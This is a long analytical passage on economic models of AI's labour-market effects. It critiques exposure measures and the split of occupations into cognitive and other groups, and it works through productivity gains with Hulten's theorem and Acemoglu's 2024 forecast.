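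The two measures also use different units, so a modeller cannot substitute one for the other. Observed exposure is a share of working time in an occupation, while the survey figure is the share of its workers who use AI. In the survey, someone who uses AI once a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day.

Bick and colleagues checked the older scores against their survey. The ability-based ranking explains 53 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations, the ζ ratings 50 percent, β 40 percent and α only about 5 percent. The scores overestimate AI use in clerical work in particular. The ζ score predicts that 54 percent of receptionists use AI, but 8 percent do. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and weak incentives limit clerical workers' use of AI.

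An occupation's average also hides large differences between people who do the same work. No activity in the survey has more than 70 percent of its workers using AI. The task alone explains about 11 percent of the variation in whether workers use AI for it, and the task and the worker's identity together explain 44 percent.

Most of these questions still do not show whether AI has taken over a task or only helps with it. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked about this more directly in a survey of 1,106 employed adults. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7 percent.

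### The 14 percent in the running example

Korinek and colleagues use observed exposure to set the reach for mid-2026. It averages 0.22 in the cognitive group and 0.01 in the all-other group. The cognitive group has 62.4 percent of employment, so the average for the economy is

$$0.624\times0.22+0.376\times0.01\approx0.14$$

These weights are shares of employment, although the reach is meant to be a share of pay. Employment and pay shares are the same in the model because it starts with equal wages in both groups, but cognitive workers actually earn more. If they received 75 percent of all pay, for example, the same group averages would give a reach of 0.17.

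Korinek and colleagues call the 14 percent conservative because the data come from August and November 2025, rarely used tasks count as zero, and assistive use counts half. The half weight is hard to justify in this model, which already has a separate parameter, the automation share, for dividing AI use into automation and augmentation. A task that AI only assists is still within its reach and should count in full. If three quarters of the use in every covered task were automation, as in the substantial scenario, removing the half weight would raise the reach from 14 to 16 percent, or to 19 percent if half were automation.

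The 0.01 for the all-other group is probably also too low. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that Google found car and machinery mechanics using its Gemini assistant to interpret test results and trace electrical faults, though nearly a third of heavily physical occupations showed no use. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 61 percent of construction equipment operators used generative AI at work, although figures for single occupations can be based on as few as 20 answers. But an error here has little effect on the total, because even if the true figure were 0.05, the reach for the whole economy would be only about 0.16.

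A larger problem is that the 2026 and 2030 values for reach come from different kinds of score. Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to span the range of feasibility ratings in the work of Eloundou and colleagues. In the substantial scenario, reach therefore rises from 0.14, based on what people did with Claude in late 2025, to 0.30, roughly the average β of 2023. Part of this rise reflects the change of measure and would appear even if AI stopped improving.

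A modeller who uses ratings throughout also has to change the adoption figure. The model uses only the product of reach and adoption, which in mid-2026 is 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4 percent of all task performances. With a reach of 0.30, adoption would have to be about 5 percent to give the same product. Keeping adoption at 10 percent would roughly double the amount of AI use in the model.

### Ratings from 2023 and scores for AI agents

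The feasibility ratings describe the AI of early 2023. As Anthropic notes, the raters had to imagine a model that could read at most 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. Image processing counted as extra software. Current models can read images and long documents, search for information, and work as agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Many tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do, and some that the raters called unexposed are now feasible.

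Bick and colleagues cite Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), who found that the same method gives notably different scores with newer models. The old ratings are still widely used. They set the range for 2030 in the running example, and they limit observed exposure, because a task that the raters scored as zero stays at zero however much people now use Claude for it. In a June 2026 review, the AI company Cohere warns that such scores describe particular AI systems at one moment, and that this limitation is more serious when analysts use the scores to inform policy.

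Agents pose a further problem for scores built task by task. An agent can take a goal, such as reviewing a lease and proposing changes, and complete every step without handing the work back. Some of the coordination that used to keep a person in the job then passes to the software. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, try to capture this with a score that multiplies four terms for each task and adds up the results:

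$$ATE_o=\sum_t w_{o,t}\times CAP_t\times COV_{t,o}\times V$$

Here $w$ is the task's importance and $CAP$ is how well AI does it. $COV$ is how fully an agent can finish the task within the job's normal workflow, and $V$ is how widely firms in a region have deployed agents. $COV$ starts at 1 and falls when the task description contains certain words. "Negotiate" lowers it by 25 percent, "prescribe" by 30 percent and "lift" by 40 percent. Gupta and Kumar study 236 office, sales, legal, financial and healthcare occupations. They calculate that 93 percent of these will pass a score of 0.35, their threshold for moderate risk, in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030.

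That result depends heavily on the assumed $V$. Their adoption curve for the Bay Area implies that $V$ is about 0.8 in mid-2026, whereas Korinek and colleagues put nationwide adoption at 0.10. With $V$ at 0.10, no score could exceed 0.10. The capability term is dated because it draws on results such as GPT-4's performance on the bar exam. The workflow term is a useful idea, but the keyword rule is a crude way to measure it. Gupta and Kumar point out that "consult with clients" receives no penalty, although it involves dealing with people. The scores are unsuitable as a reach in any case, because they already include adoption, which the model would then count twice.

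### Why high exposure does not mean job loss

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, but people who hear that a job is "80 percent exposed" often picture 80 percent of it disappearing. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, describes how a ranking of occupations by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spread online as a forecast of job losses. Karpathy had used a language model to quickly estimate how digital each job was, and said he never meant it as a serious forecast.

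An exposure score cannot predict employment by itself because, as with a single assisted task, the effect depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose an occupation has an exposure score of 50 percent, meaning that half of its working time goes to exposed tasks, and AI halves the time each of those tasks takes. The same output then needs 25 percent fewer hours. If the price also falls by 25 percent, total hours fall by 13 percent with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, do not change with an elasticity of 1, and rise by 33 percent with an elasticity of 2.

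How AI affects a job also depends on which tasks remain, as in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model. The essay compares a management consultant, who does seven or eight different things, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. The consultant has the higher exposure score. But if AI prepares the slides and the first analysis, the consultant can spend more time with clients and may become more valuable. If AI can drive the truck, little of the driver's job is left, and the firm has a stronger reason to pay for the technology because it could save a whole salary.

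Wages in an exposed occupation can also rise or fall. Korinek and colleagues cite a model by Autor and Thompson (2025) in which automating an occupation's less expert tasks raises pay for the remaining job, while automating its expert tasks lowers it. An average exposure score does not distinguish between the two kinds of task.

Anthropic describes observed exposure as a measure of "displacement risk", which could lead readers to mistake it for a measure of job loss. It is closer to displacement than the β ratings are, because it gives assistive use half weight. To support the measure, Anthropic reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts growth about 0.6 percentage points lower, over 2024 to 2034, for occupations with 10 points more exposure. The β ratings alone show no such link. However, the link is with forecast growth rather than actual job losses, and it shrinks by 45 percent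 when Yin and Ogut correct for who uses Claude. They argue that usage data reflect help for current users better than the replacement of workers, since displaced workers no longer appear in the conversations.

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect about 48 percent of cognitive work by 2030 (0.30 / 0.624). The cognitive group's employment falls by only 3.9 percent, because firms use AI in less than half of the work it can affect and only part of that use displaces workers.

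## Sorting occupations into an exposed and an unexposed group

Exposure scores differ across occupations, and a model that treated each occupation separately would need a wage, a headcount and a rate of job-changing for each one. Korinek and colleagues instead use two groups, one that AI affects directly and one that it does not. The dividing line determines who can lose work to AI in the model and which job changes count as difficult.

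### Where the line runs

The split follows the major groups of the Standard Occupational Classification, which US government statisticians use to sort jobs. Korinek and colleagues call twelve of the 22 non-military major groups cognitive and put the other ten in the all-other group. They place each occupation with its major group, whatever its own exposure score. The table gives the number of jobs and average pay in each major group in May 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

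| Major group | Jobs (millions) | Average annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| *Cognitive group* | *87.1* | *$86,300* |
| Management | 11.1 | $145,260 |
| Business and financial operations | 10.5 | $95,230 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5.3 | $120,080 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2.6 | $106,830 |
| Life, physical and social science | 1.5 | $94,600 |
| Community and social service | 2.7 | $63,410 |
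| Legal | 1.3 | $139,510 |
| Educational instruction and library | 9.1 | $67,540 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.0 | $79,790 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 9.8 | $108,700 |
| Sales and related | 13.4 | $54,960 |
| Office and administrative support | 17.8 | $51,560 |
| *All-other group* | *68.4* | *$48,700* |
| Healthcare support | 7.9 | $40,800 |
| Protective service | 3.8 | $60,720 |
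| Food preparation and serving | 13.7 | $37,150 |
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 4.5 | $40,880 |
| Personal care and service | 3.3 | $41,070 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.4 | $41,510 |
| Construction and extraction | 6.4 | $65,360 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 6.1 | $63,320 |
| Production | 8.6 | $51,600 |
| Transportation and material moving | 13.7 | $49,850 |

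In this table the cognitive group has 56 percent of jobs, but the model uses 62.4 percent. The model's figure comes from the 2025 Current Population Survey, which interviews households, while the table comes from a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed, private households and most farms. The two surveys differ mainly on management and professional work, which accounts for 43.6 percent of workers in the household survey, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 36 percent of jobs in the employer survey.

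Anthropic's online version of the model calls the two groups "knowledge workers" and "all other workers", which is misleading. The first group includes 3.9 million retail salespeople, 3.1 million cashiers, 1.6 million teaching assistants and 329,000 mail carriers. The second includes 42,000 medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recordings, because they are classified under healthcare support. Farmers are in the first group because they are classified under management, while farmhands are in the second.

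### What the split assumes

The model assumes that AI does not affect any task in the all-other group. The group's observed exposure averages 0.01, which is close to zero. The assumption matters mainly for counting the people who have to change occupation. If AI does not affect a group's tasks, the group's demand for workers depends only on total output and the wage. Korinek and colleagues therefore calculate how many more workers the all-other group will need, and the same number must leave the cognitive group. This shortcut fails if AI also helps workers in the all-other group, such as mechanics. Because tasks are complements, a mechanic who works faster needs less time in total, and the group would hire fewer people.

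**Workers within a group are identical and earn one wage.** The cognitive group includes pediatric surgeons, who average $502,050 a year, and cashiers, who average $33,180. The model therefore cannot show one cognitive occupation gaining while another loses, or an experienced worker doing better than a new one. Both groups also start with the same wage, and a gap opens only as AI displaces workers.

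**Workers can do any task in their own group.** When a new cognitive task appears, someone in the cognitive group can do it immediately. A worker who loses a cognitive job still needs time to find another, but moving to a different cognitive occupation is no harder than staying in the same one. Changing occupation therefore adds difficulty only when it means changing groups. A cashier who becomes an architect stays in the same group, but one who becomes a shelf stocker changes groups, because the classification puts stockers under transportation and material moving.

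The model adds new tasks only to the cognitive group, which reduces the number of people who have to change groups. In the substantial scenario for 2030, if everyone who had to move had already done so, the model would put cognitive employment 4.8 percent below its starting level. If the new tasks were in the all-other group instead, the drop would be 8.7 percent. Some new work probably will appear in that group, such as cleaning, charging and retrieving driverless taxis.

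In the model, people who change groups immediately earn the new group's wage. By 2030 in the substantial scenario, the all-other wage is 5.9 percent above the no-AI path and the cognitive wage is 0.3 percent below it. Both groups start with the same wage, so a worker who moves from the cognitive group to the all-other group earns about 6 percent more than one who stays. Korinek and colleagues cite research in which displaced workers who find new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. They list as a limitation that the model leaves out this loss.

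**All cognitive work eventually comes within AI's reach.** The reach follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 62.4 percent of labour's tasks, which is the whole cognitive group. This upper limit has little effect before 2030, because the scenarios fix the reach in mid-2026 and in 2030, and the limit only changes the path in between. In the substantial scenario, lowering the limit to 40 percent would raise the reach at the start of 2028 from 20 percent to 21 percent. A longer projection would depend much more on the limit.

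The paper is not consistent about this limit. When Korinek and colleagues convert survey answers into a value for the reach, they count at most 95 percent of knowledge work, because some of it will still have to be done in person. The survey also gives a reason to doubt high values. Respondents in cognitive occupations expected AI to be able to do a median of 27 percent of their own working hours by 2030, but their answers about a list of eight tasks, such as bookkeeping and drafting contracts, implied 71 percent. The 27 percent figure would make the reach about 17 percent, less than in the modest scenario.

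### Nurses and drivers

Registered nursing is partly desk work, and Anthropic uses a nurse to explain how AI changes a job. It later names nursing and electrical work as "less exposed" jobs that displaced coders and call-centre workers may have to take. Korinek and colleagues use the same two jobs to explain why it is hard to change groups, since a software engineer cannot become an electrician or a nurse straight away.

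The electrician fits the model, but the nurse does not, because registered nurses are healthcare practitioners and so belong to the same cognitive group as engineers. In the model, an engineer who becomes a nurse stays in the same group and faces none of the extra difficulty that the example is meant to illustrate. Nurses also share the cognitive group's slight fall in pay relative to the no-AI path, although hospitals that were hiring displaced workers would more likely be raising wages.

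The 3.4 million registered nurses hold 2.2 percent of jobs and earn 3.2 percent of pay in the employer survey. Moving them to the all-other group would leave GDP in the model almost unchanged if the reach stayed at 30 percent. But the same displacement would be concentrated on fewer people, so cognitive employment would eventually fall by 5.2 percent instead of 4.8. Moving all healthcare practitioners, including doctors and pharmacists, would make the fall 6.2 percent.

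The model treats all 4.4 million motor vehicle operators counted in the employer survey as unexposed, including 2.1 million drivers of heavy trucks. But in November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, was giving more than half a million rides a week.

So far, this is a small share of driving. If a full-time taxi driver gives 80 rides a week, half a million weekly rides would take about 6,000 drivers, or 0.1 percent of the total. Driverless vehicles also still face limits, including on the freeways that long-haul trucks would need. California barred Waymo from freeways that month after several of its cars entered a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide.

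The direction in which the model moves workers is a bigger problem than its numbers. Displaced office workers move to the all-other group, where jobs and wages grow, and driving is one of the largest occupations in that group. The model leaves out advances in robotics, but automated driving does not fit neatly under that exclusion, because the vehicle already does the physical work and the driver contributes perception and judgement, which software can now replace on some roads.

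Both cases come from sorting whole occupations. A model that sorted tasks could count a nurse's charting as exposed and bathing patients as unexposed. It would then need data on how much time each nurse spends on each task, which the official task lists lack.

### The share of workers and the share of pay

The model defines the reach as a pay-weighted share of labour's tasks, so the size of the cognitive group should be its share of pay. The 62.4 percent figure is instead its share of workers. Korinek and colleagues list it as a share of employment among their parameters, and use it as a share of the wage bill when they convert survey answers. The two shares are equal in the model but differ widely in the American economy.

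Multiplying jobs by average pay for each major group in the Bureau of Labor Statistics table gives total pay of $10.85 trillion, of which the cognitive group earns $7.52 trillion. That is 69 percent of pay for 56 percent of jobs. The average cognitive job pays 1.77 times as much as the average job in the other group. Applying this ratio to the model's own count of workers gives

$$\frac{0.624\times1.77}{0.624\times1.77+0.376}\approx0.75$$

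The cognitive share of pay is therefore about 69 to 75 percent, depending on which survey is used to count workers. For most occupations, the Bureau calculates annual pay as if everyone worked 2,080 hours a year, which overstates what part-time workers earn. If part-time work is more common in restaurants than in offices, the cognitive share is higher than this estimate. The survey also excludes overtime pay, which probably makes the estimate too high.

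Using the pay share would change several numbers in the model:

| | Share of workers (62.4%) | Share of pay (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach in mid-2026 | 14% | 17% |
| Upper limit on the reach | 62% | 75% |
| Share of cognitive work that AI can affect in 2030, substantial scenario | 48% | 40% |
| Share of cognitive work lost to automation by 2030, net of new tasks | 10.8% | 9.0% |

The last row is based on the 6.75 percent of its tasks that labour loses in the substantial scenario. If cognitive workers earn more, the same amount of pay represents fewer workers, so fewer people are at risk for a given reach. These figures leave out output growth, which brings back some of the jobs.

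The model's GDP for 2030 would not change if the reach stayed at 30 percent, because the equations for productivity, the average wage and the labour share use the reach but not the size of the group. The mistake mostly affects how many people have to change occupation.

To correct it properly, a modeller would have to let the groups start with different wages and track both shares, not just change a number. Moving people between groups would then reduce output, because under perfect competition a worker who goes from a job paying $86,300 to one paying $48,700 also produces $37,600 less. In the substantial scenario, employment in the all-other group grows by 4.6 percent, an increase equal to about 1.7 percent of all workers. If those workers' pay fell by $37,600 on average, total pay would fall by about 0.9 percent and GDP by about half a percent, compared with a gain from AI of 8.3 percent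 in that scenario.

That estimate depends on which workers move. Management and professional jobs pay about $104,900 on average, so someone who left one for an average job in the other group would lose more than half their pay. Sales and office jobs pay about $53,000 on average, so the same move would cut pay by only 8 percent. Part of the pay gap also reflects education and skills that workers would keep when they moved. All cognitive workers are identical in the model, so it cannot predict which of them would move.

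### Other ways to divide the economy in two

Korinek and colleagues concede that sorting occupations into two groups is a simplification, because some are far more exposed than others and many are partly cognitive. They defend their split by noting that Claude use falls almost entirely on one side of it, and that surveys of AI use and ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly do show a similar pattern. This defence is reasonable for averages but weaker for individual occupations, since a more recent survey by Bick and colleagues found that most construction equipment operators use generative AI at work. Other economists have split occupations differently because they were asking different questions.

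Autor, Levy and Murnane divided tasks into routine and nonroutine to explain what computers did to jobs. This division groups filing clerks with assembly-line workers, and managers with janitors. Acemoglu and Autor combined it with the division between cognitive and manual work to get four groups. Korinek and colleagues' cognitive group merges two of the four, managers and professionals with sales and office workers, although average pay differs by a factor of two between them. Whether a task is routine is now a poor guide to its exposure, because language models draft contracts and write software, which are nonroutine tasks.

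*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, by Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu (2025), divides production into an intelligence sector and a physical sector to find out how far growth can go if AI improves as fast as computing but machines and buildings do not. The two sectors are complements, so each further increase in AI adds less output unless the physical sector grows too. In the model, machines can also automate physical work, but later, because the price of AI falls faster than the price of physical equipment. In the baseline simulation, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. Drivers would be easier to place in such a model because it can divide their work between the two sectors.

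A third way to split occupations is by whether the work can be done remotely. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that 37 percent of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. This split puts accountants and programmers in the exposed group and nurses and cashiers in the unexposed group. It matches the abilities of software without a body more closely than the cognitive split does. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used the remote split to ask how much the economy would grow if AI could do all remote work.

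The answer to Barnett's question depends mostly on how well remote work can replace in-person work. In a hypothetical economy that uses only labour, remote work accounts for 46 percent of pay. AI then makes remote work free and unlimited, while the same people carry on with the in-person work.

| Elasticity between remote and in-person work | Output, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|
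| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 11.8 |

Output would rise further as former remote workers took in-person jobs. A modeller who divides the economy into two groups therefore has to justify the elasticity of substitution between them at least as carefully as the choice of dividing line, and there is little direct evidence for either. Dividing occupations by whether they can be done remotely also misses some exposed work, since many in-person workers spend part of the day on tasks that AI could do, such as a nurse's charting.

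The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) sorts occupations by exposure and then by complementarity. An occupation has high complementarity if AI is more likely to help its workers than to replace them, for instance because mistakes are serious or the job involves a lot of face-to-face contact. Judges and surgeons score high on both measures, while telemarketers have high exposure and low complementarity. In advanced economies, about 60 percent of jobs are highly exposed, and roughly half of those have low complementarity.

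In the running example, the IMF's second sorting would give each occupation its own automation share. Korinek and colleagues apply 75 percent to all cognitive work, so AI automates the same fraction of its uses in surgery as in telemarketing. The IMF's sorting would concentrate displacement on clerical and sales workers. Its weakness is that complementarity partly reflects current laws and customs, such as the requirement that a human judge decide a case, and governments and firms can change them.

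## Working out the gain in productivity

The gain in productivity depends on how much work people and firms do with AI and on how much cheaper AI makes that work. It does not depend on the split into two groups, which determines who can lose work. Korinek and colleagues therefore calculate the gain using only reach, adoption and the gain per task. They use the automation share and the reinstatement ratio later, to work out who receives the gain and how many workers have to move.

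### Where the inputs come from

The three scenarios use the same values for reach and adoption in mid-2026 and differ after that. The last column gives the median answers from a survey of US adults.

| Quantity | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 | Survey, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach ($m$) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Adoption ($d$) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
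| Gain per task ($a$) | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Automation share ($\psi$) | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Reinstatement ratio ($\rho$) | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | not asked |

The starting value for AI's reach is based on recorded Claude use, and the final value falls within the range of the 2023 feasibility ratings. Part of the increase comes from this change of measure.

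For adoption, Korinek and colleagues start from a Census Bureau survey of American firms. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. But a firm that uses AI uses it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time, so they lowered their adoption estimate to 10 percent. The size of that reduction is a judgement, and the 2030 values are also assumptions. Generative AI has spread faster than those values imply, while most earlier technologies spread far more slowly.

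The gain per task starts at 35, 42 or 57 percent more output per unit of cost, depending on the scenario. These values reflect field trials and results from firms that adopted AI early. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used conversations with Claude to estimate a much larger log gain of 1.6, or about five times the output. That figure probably overstates the gain on an average task, because people tend to bring Claude the work it does well. The modest scenario keeps the log gain at 0.30 (35 percent) until 2030, and the extreme scenario raises it to 0.8, half of the Claude estimate.

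The automation share in the modest and substantial scenarios also comes from Claude data. The modest scenario matches use on Claude's consumer site, about half of which looks like automation, meaning that the user delegates the task to the model. The substantial scenario matches use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software, where the share is about three quarters. The extreme scenario's 90 percent is a guess about a world of AI agents.

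The evidence for the reinstatement ratio is historical. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario uses the ratio from the later period, while the extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

### What Americans expect

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents also said how widely people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

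The median respondent expected AI to do six of the eight tasks by 2030. Korinek and colleagues convert this into 71 percent of cognitive work, or 44 percent of all work. The conversion gives every task the same weight, so monthly bookkeeping counts as much as work worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The adoption answer does not quite fit the model either. The question was about the share of *tasks* that people will regularly use AI for, whereas adoption in the model is the share of performances. If people regularly use AI for 40 percent of the tasks it can do, but in only half the performances of each, adoption is 20 percent.

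The median gain of 0.44 is sensitive to small changes in the survey responses, because the middle respondent falls almost exactly on the boundary between "a little less time", which counts as 0.22, and "about half the time", which counts as 0.69. About 30 percent of respondents said AI saves no time on a task that suits it, and 49 percent said it at least halves the time. Korinek and colleagues interpolate between the two values. The question was also about today's AI, but they use the answer for 2030.

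Only 3,259 people answered all five questions. Running the model on each person's answers separately gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent. Anthropic's web guide gives 10 percent, which is about what the model produces when it is run once, using the median answer to each question.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem turns these inputs into a gain for the whole economy. If the cost of a task falls slightly, TFP rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of total spending. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) applies the same rule to a loss. If productivity falls by 10 percent in a technology that accounts for 20 percent of spending, total output falls by 2 percent.

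In the running example, labour's tasks account for a share $s_L$ of spending, which is 60 percent. Firms use AI in a fraction $m \times d$ of those tasks, and each use lowers the cost by $a$, so

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

Hulten's theorem works because firms in a competitive economy have already put each hour of work where it is worth most. When letters become cheaper to draft, some clerks move to other tasks. But the last hour of work was worth about the same in every task, so moving clerks adds almost nothing to the direct saving on letters.

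That reasoning assumes that markets are competitive, doubling all inputs doubles output, and the change is small. If some firms charge well above cost, an hour of work is worth more at one firm than at another, so moving workers between firms can add to the gain or reduce it. The theorem does not require any particular way of combining tasks, so the elasticity $\sigma$ does not appear in the formula.

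The automation share does not appear either, because the model assumes that automated and assisted uses of AI save equally. If automated uses saved 0.45 and assisted uses 0.20, increasing the automation share from 50 to 90 percent in the substantial scenario would raise the TFP gain from 0.023 to 0.031.

### The gain in each scenario

At the start of 2030 in the substantial scenario, the 12 percent of labour's tasks that firms do with AI account for 7.2 percent of all spending, and AI lowers their cost by 0.45:

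$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.032$$

TFP is therefore about 3 percent higher than it would be without AI. The exact solution of the model is slightly lower, at 0.029. It comes from the price of the whole bundle of tasks:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} = -\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\,\ln\!\left[1 - s_L\, m\, d\left(1-e^{-(1-\sigma)a}\right)\right]$$

The two results differ because tasks are complements. As some tasks become cheaper, their share of spending shrinks, so further savings apply to a smaller base. The difference grows with the size of the change.

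| | Labour's tasks done with AI | Hulten's formula | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Substantial | 12% | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| Extreme | 30% | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Survey medians | 18% | 0.046 | 0.042 |

The insurer's drafting software shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Drafting takes 21 percent of spending on a claim. The slower software lowers the cost of a letter by 4 percent, and Hulten's formula and the exact solution both give a saving of 0.8 percent on a whole claim. The faster software lowers the cost of a letter by 44 percent, or 0.59 in logarithms. Hulten's formula then gives a saving of 0.126 and the exact solution 0.112.

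### Acemoglu's forecast

The same formula can give a much smaller gain. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, forecast that AI would raise American TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years. His inputs correspond to those of the substantial scenario.

| | Acemoglu, over ten years | Substantial scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 | 0.60 |
| Share of labour's tasks that AI can affect | 0.20 | 0.30 |
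| Share of those done with AI | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Saving per task | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Gain in TFP | 0.0066 | 0.032 |

The fivefold difference comes from several inputs. Each of Acemoglu's last three inputs is smaller by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, and these factors multiply. Part of the gap in the cost saving comes from the units, because a 27 percent fall in cost is 0.31 in logarithms. The modest scenario has about the same gain per task, and nearly the same effect on TFP, as Acemoglu's forecast.

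The 20 percent comes from GPT-4's ratings of tasks in Eloundou and colleagues' study. Acemoglu counted a task only if AI could do more than half of it, and weighted occupations by pay. The 23 percent is the estimated share of work exposed to computer vision that firms could profitably automate within ten years. Acemoglu applied it to all AI because he had no equivalent estimate for language models. The 27 percent is the average result of two trials, in which ChatGPT made people 40 percent faster at short writing tasks and an AI assistant made customer service agents 14 percent faster.

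Acemoglu left out a trial in which programmers finished a task 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, because the tool suited that task unusually well. Including it would raise his forecast to 0.89 percent. Raising the share of AI-exposed tasks that are profitable to automate from 23 to 30 percent has about the same effect.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares this paper with another 2024 paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same formula but reach a very different forecast because they choose different inputs.

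Acemoglu's forecast rests on evidence from 2023, and adoption is the input that has changed the most since then. He considered his figure an upper bound partly because fewer than 1.5 percent of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and he expected adoption to grow slowly. By late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, and by May 2026, 45 percent of workers in the survey by Bick and colleagues used generative AI in their jobs. The mid-2026 values in the substantial scenario already imply a TFP gain of 0.3 percent (0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35), nearly half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. However, this gain is calculated from rough inputs, and nobody has observed it in national data.

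The share of tasks that AI can affect has probably risen too, because the ratings describe the AI of early 2023. The evidence on the saving per task is more mixed. In a September 2025 review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, so Acemoglu's 27 percent still looks reasonable for real workplaces. The 42 percent that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026 is above the field range, but models newer than those in the review may save more.

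*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a gain about three times Acemoglu's in trials of consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It then multiplies a projected productivity effect of 175.1 percent by 19.9 percent of tasks and a labour share of 57 percent to get about 20 percent. This puts a large rise in output into a formula meant for small falls in cost. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour costs 64 percent less per unit, and the exact solution with $\sigma$ at 0.5 gives a gain of about 10 percent. The calculation also omits Acemoglu's 23 percent, the share of affected tasks for which firms would use AI. Including it reduces the gain to about 2 percent.

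### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that more than 70 percent of experiments use simple, well-defined tasks, which AI does well. Applying these results to all the work AI might affect assumes that AI will save as much time on a difficult negotiation as on a press release.

Acemoglu tried to correct for this. He calls a task easy to learn if there is a reliable measure of success and a simple link between what someone does and how it turns out. Drafting, transcribing and classifying are easy by this definition, while advising, diagnosing and testifying are hard. He and his research assistant sorted 500 tasks by hand and trained an algorithm to sort the rest, which classed about 73 percent of the exposed work as easy. For hard tasks he assumed a saving of 7 percent, half of what the customer service trial found, and he makes clear that this figure is a guess.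 The correction lowered his forecast of the productivity gain from 0.66 to 0.53 percent.

The same correction has a larger effect on the running example. If 27 percent of the work done with AI in 2030 were hard and saved a quarter as much as the rest, the gain in the substantial scenario would fall from 0.032 to 0.026. The hard share could well be higher, because the scenario doubles the reach, and people usually give AI the easy tasks first. Korinek and colleagues assume that the average gain rises from 0.35 to 0.45 while AI spreads into this harder work. Better models could achieve that, but the gain on the original tasks would have to rise by more than the average.

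### Firms that use AI and tasks done with AI

Surveys usually report how many firms or workers use AI, which a modeller can easily mistake for adoption in the model. Replacing the model's 10 percent with the 32 percent of workers whose firms used AI in mid-2026 would raise the TFP gain from 0.3 to 0.9 percent. Using the 45 percent of workers who used generative AI themselves would raise it to 1.3 percent.

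Gains that large would be hard to reconcile with the data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on total productivity to be small so far.

The model uses only the product of reach and adoption, so it would be enough to know what share of all paid work people do with AI. A survey of the hours workers spend on tasks with AI would estimate this share better than a count of firms, but it would miss work that software does with nobody present.

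### Faster discovery of ideas

AI can also raise productivity by speeding up research. Korinek and colleagues model this with an equation for the growth of the stock of ideas, $A$, which makes workers more productive at every task:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\nu\, R^{\lambda} A^{\phi-1}$$

Here $R$ is spending on research, $\nu$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ is 1, so 10 percent more research raises the growth rate of ideas by 10 percent. The exponent $\phi-1$ is −2.86, a value from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on American research since the 1930s. Each 1 percent added to the stock of ideas lowers its growth rate by nearly 3 percent, because ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

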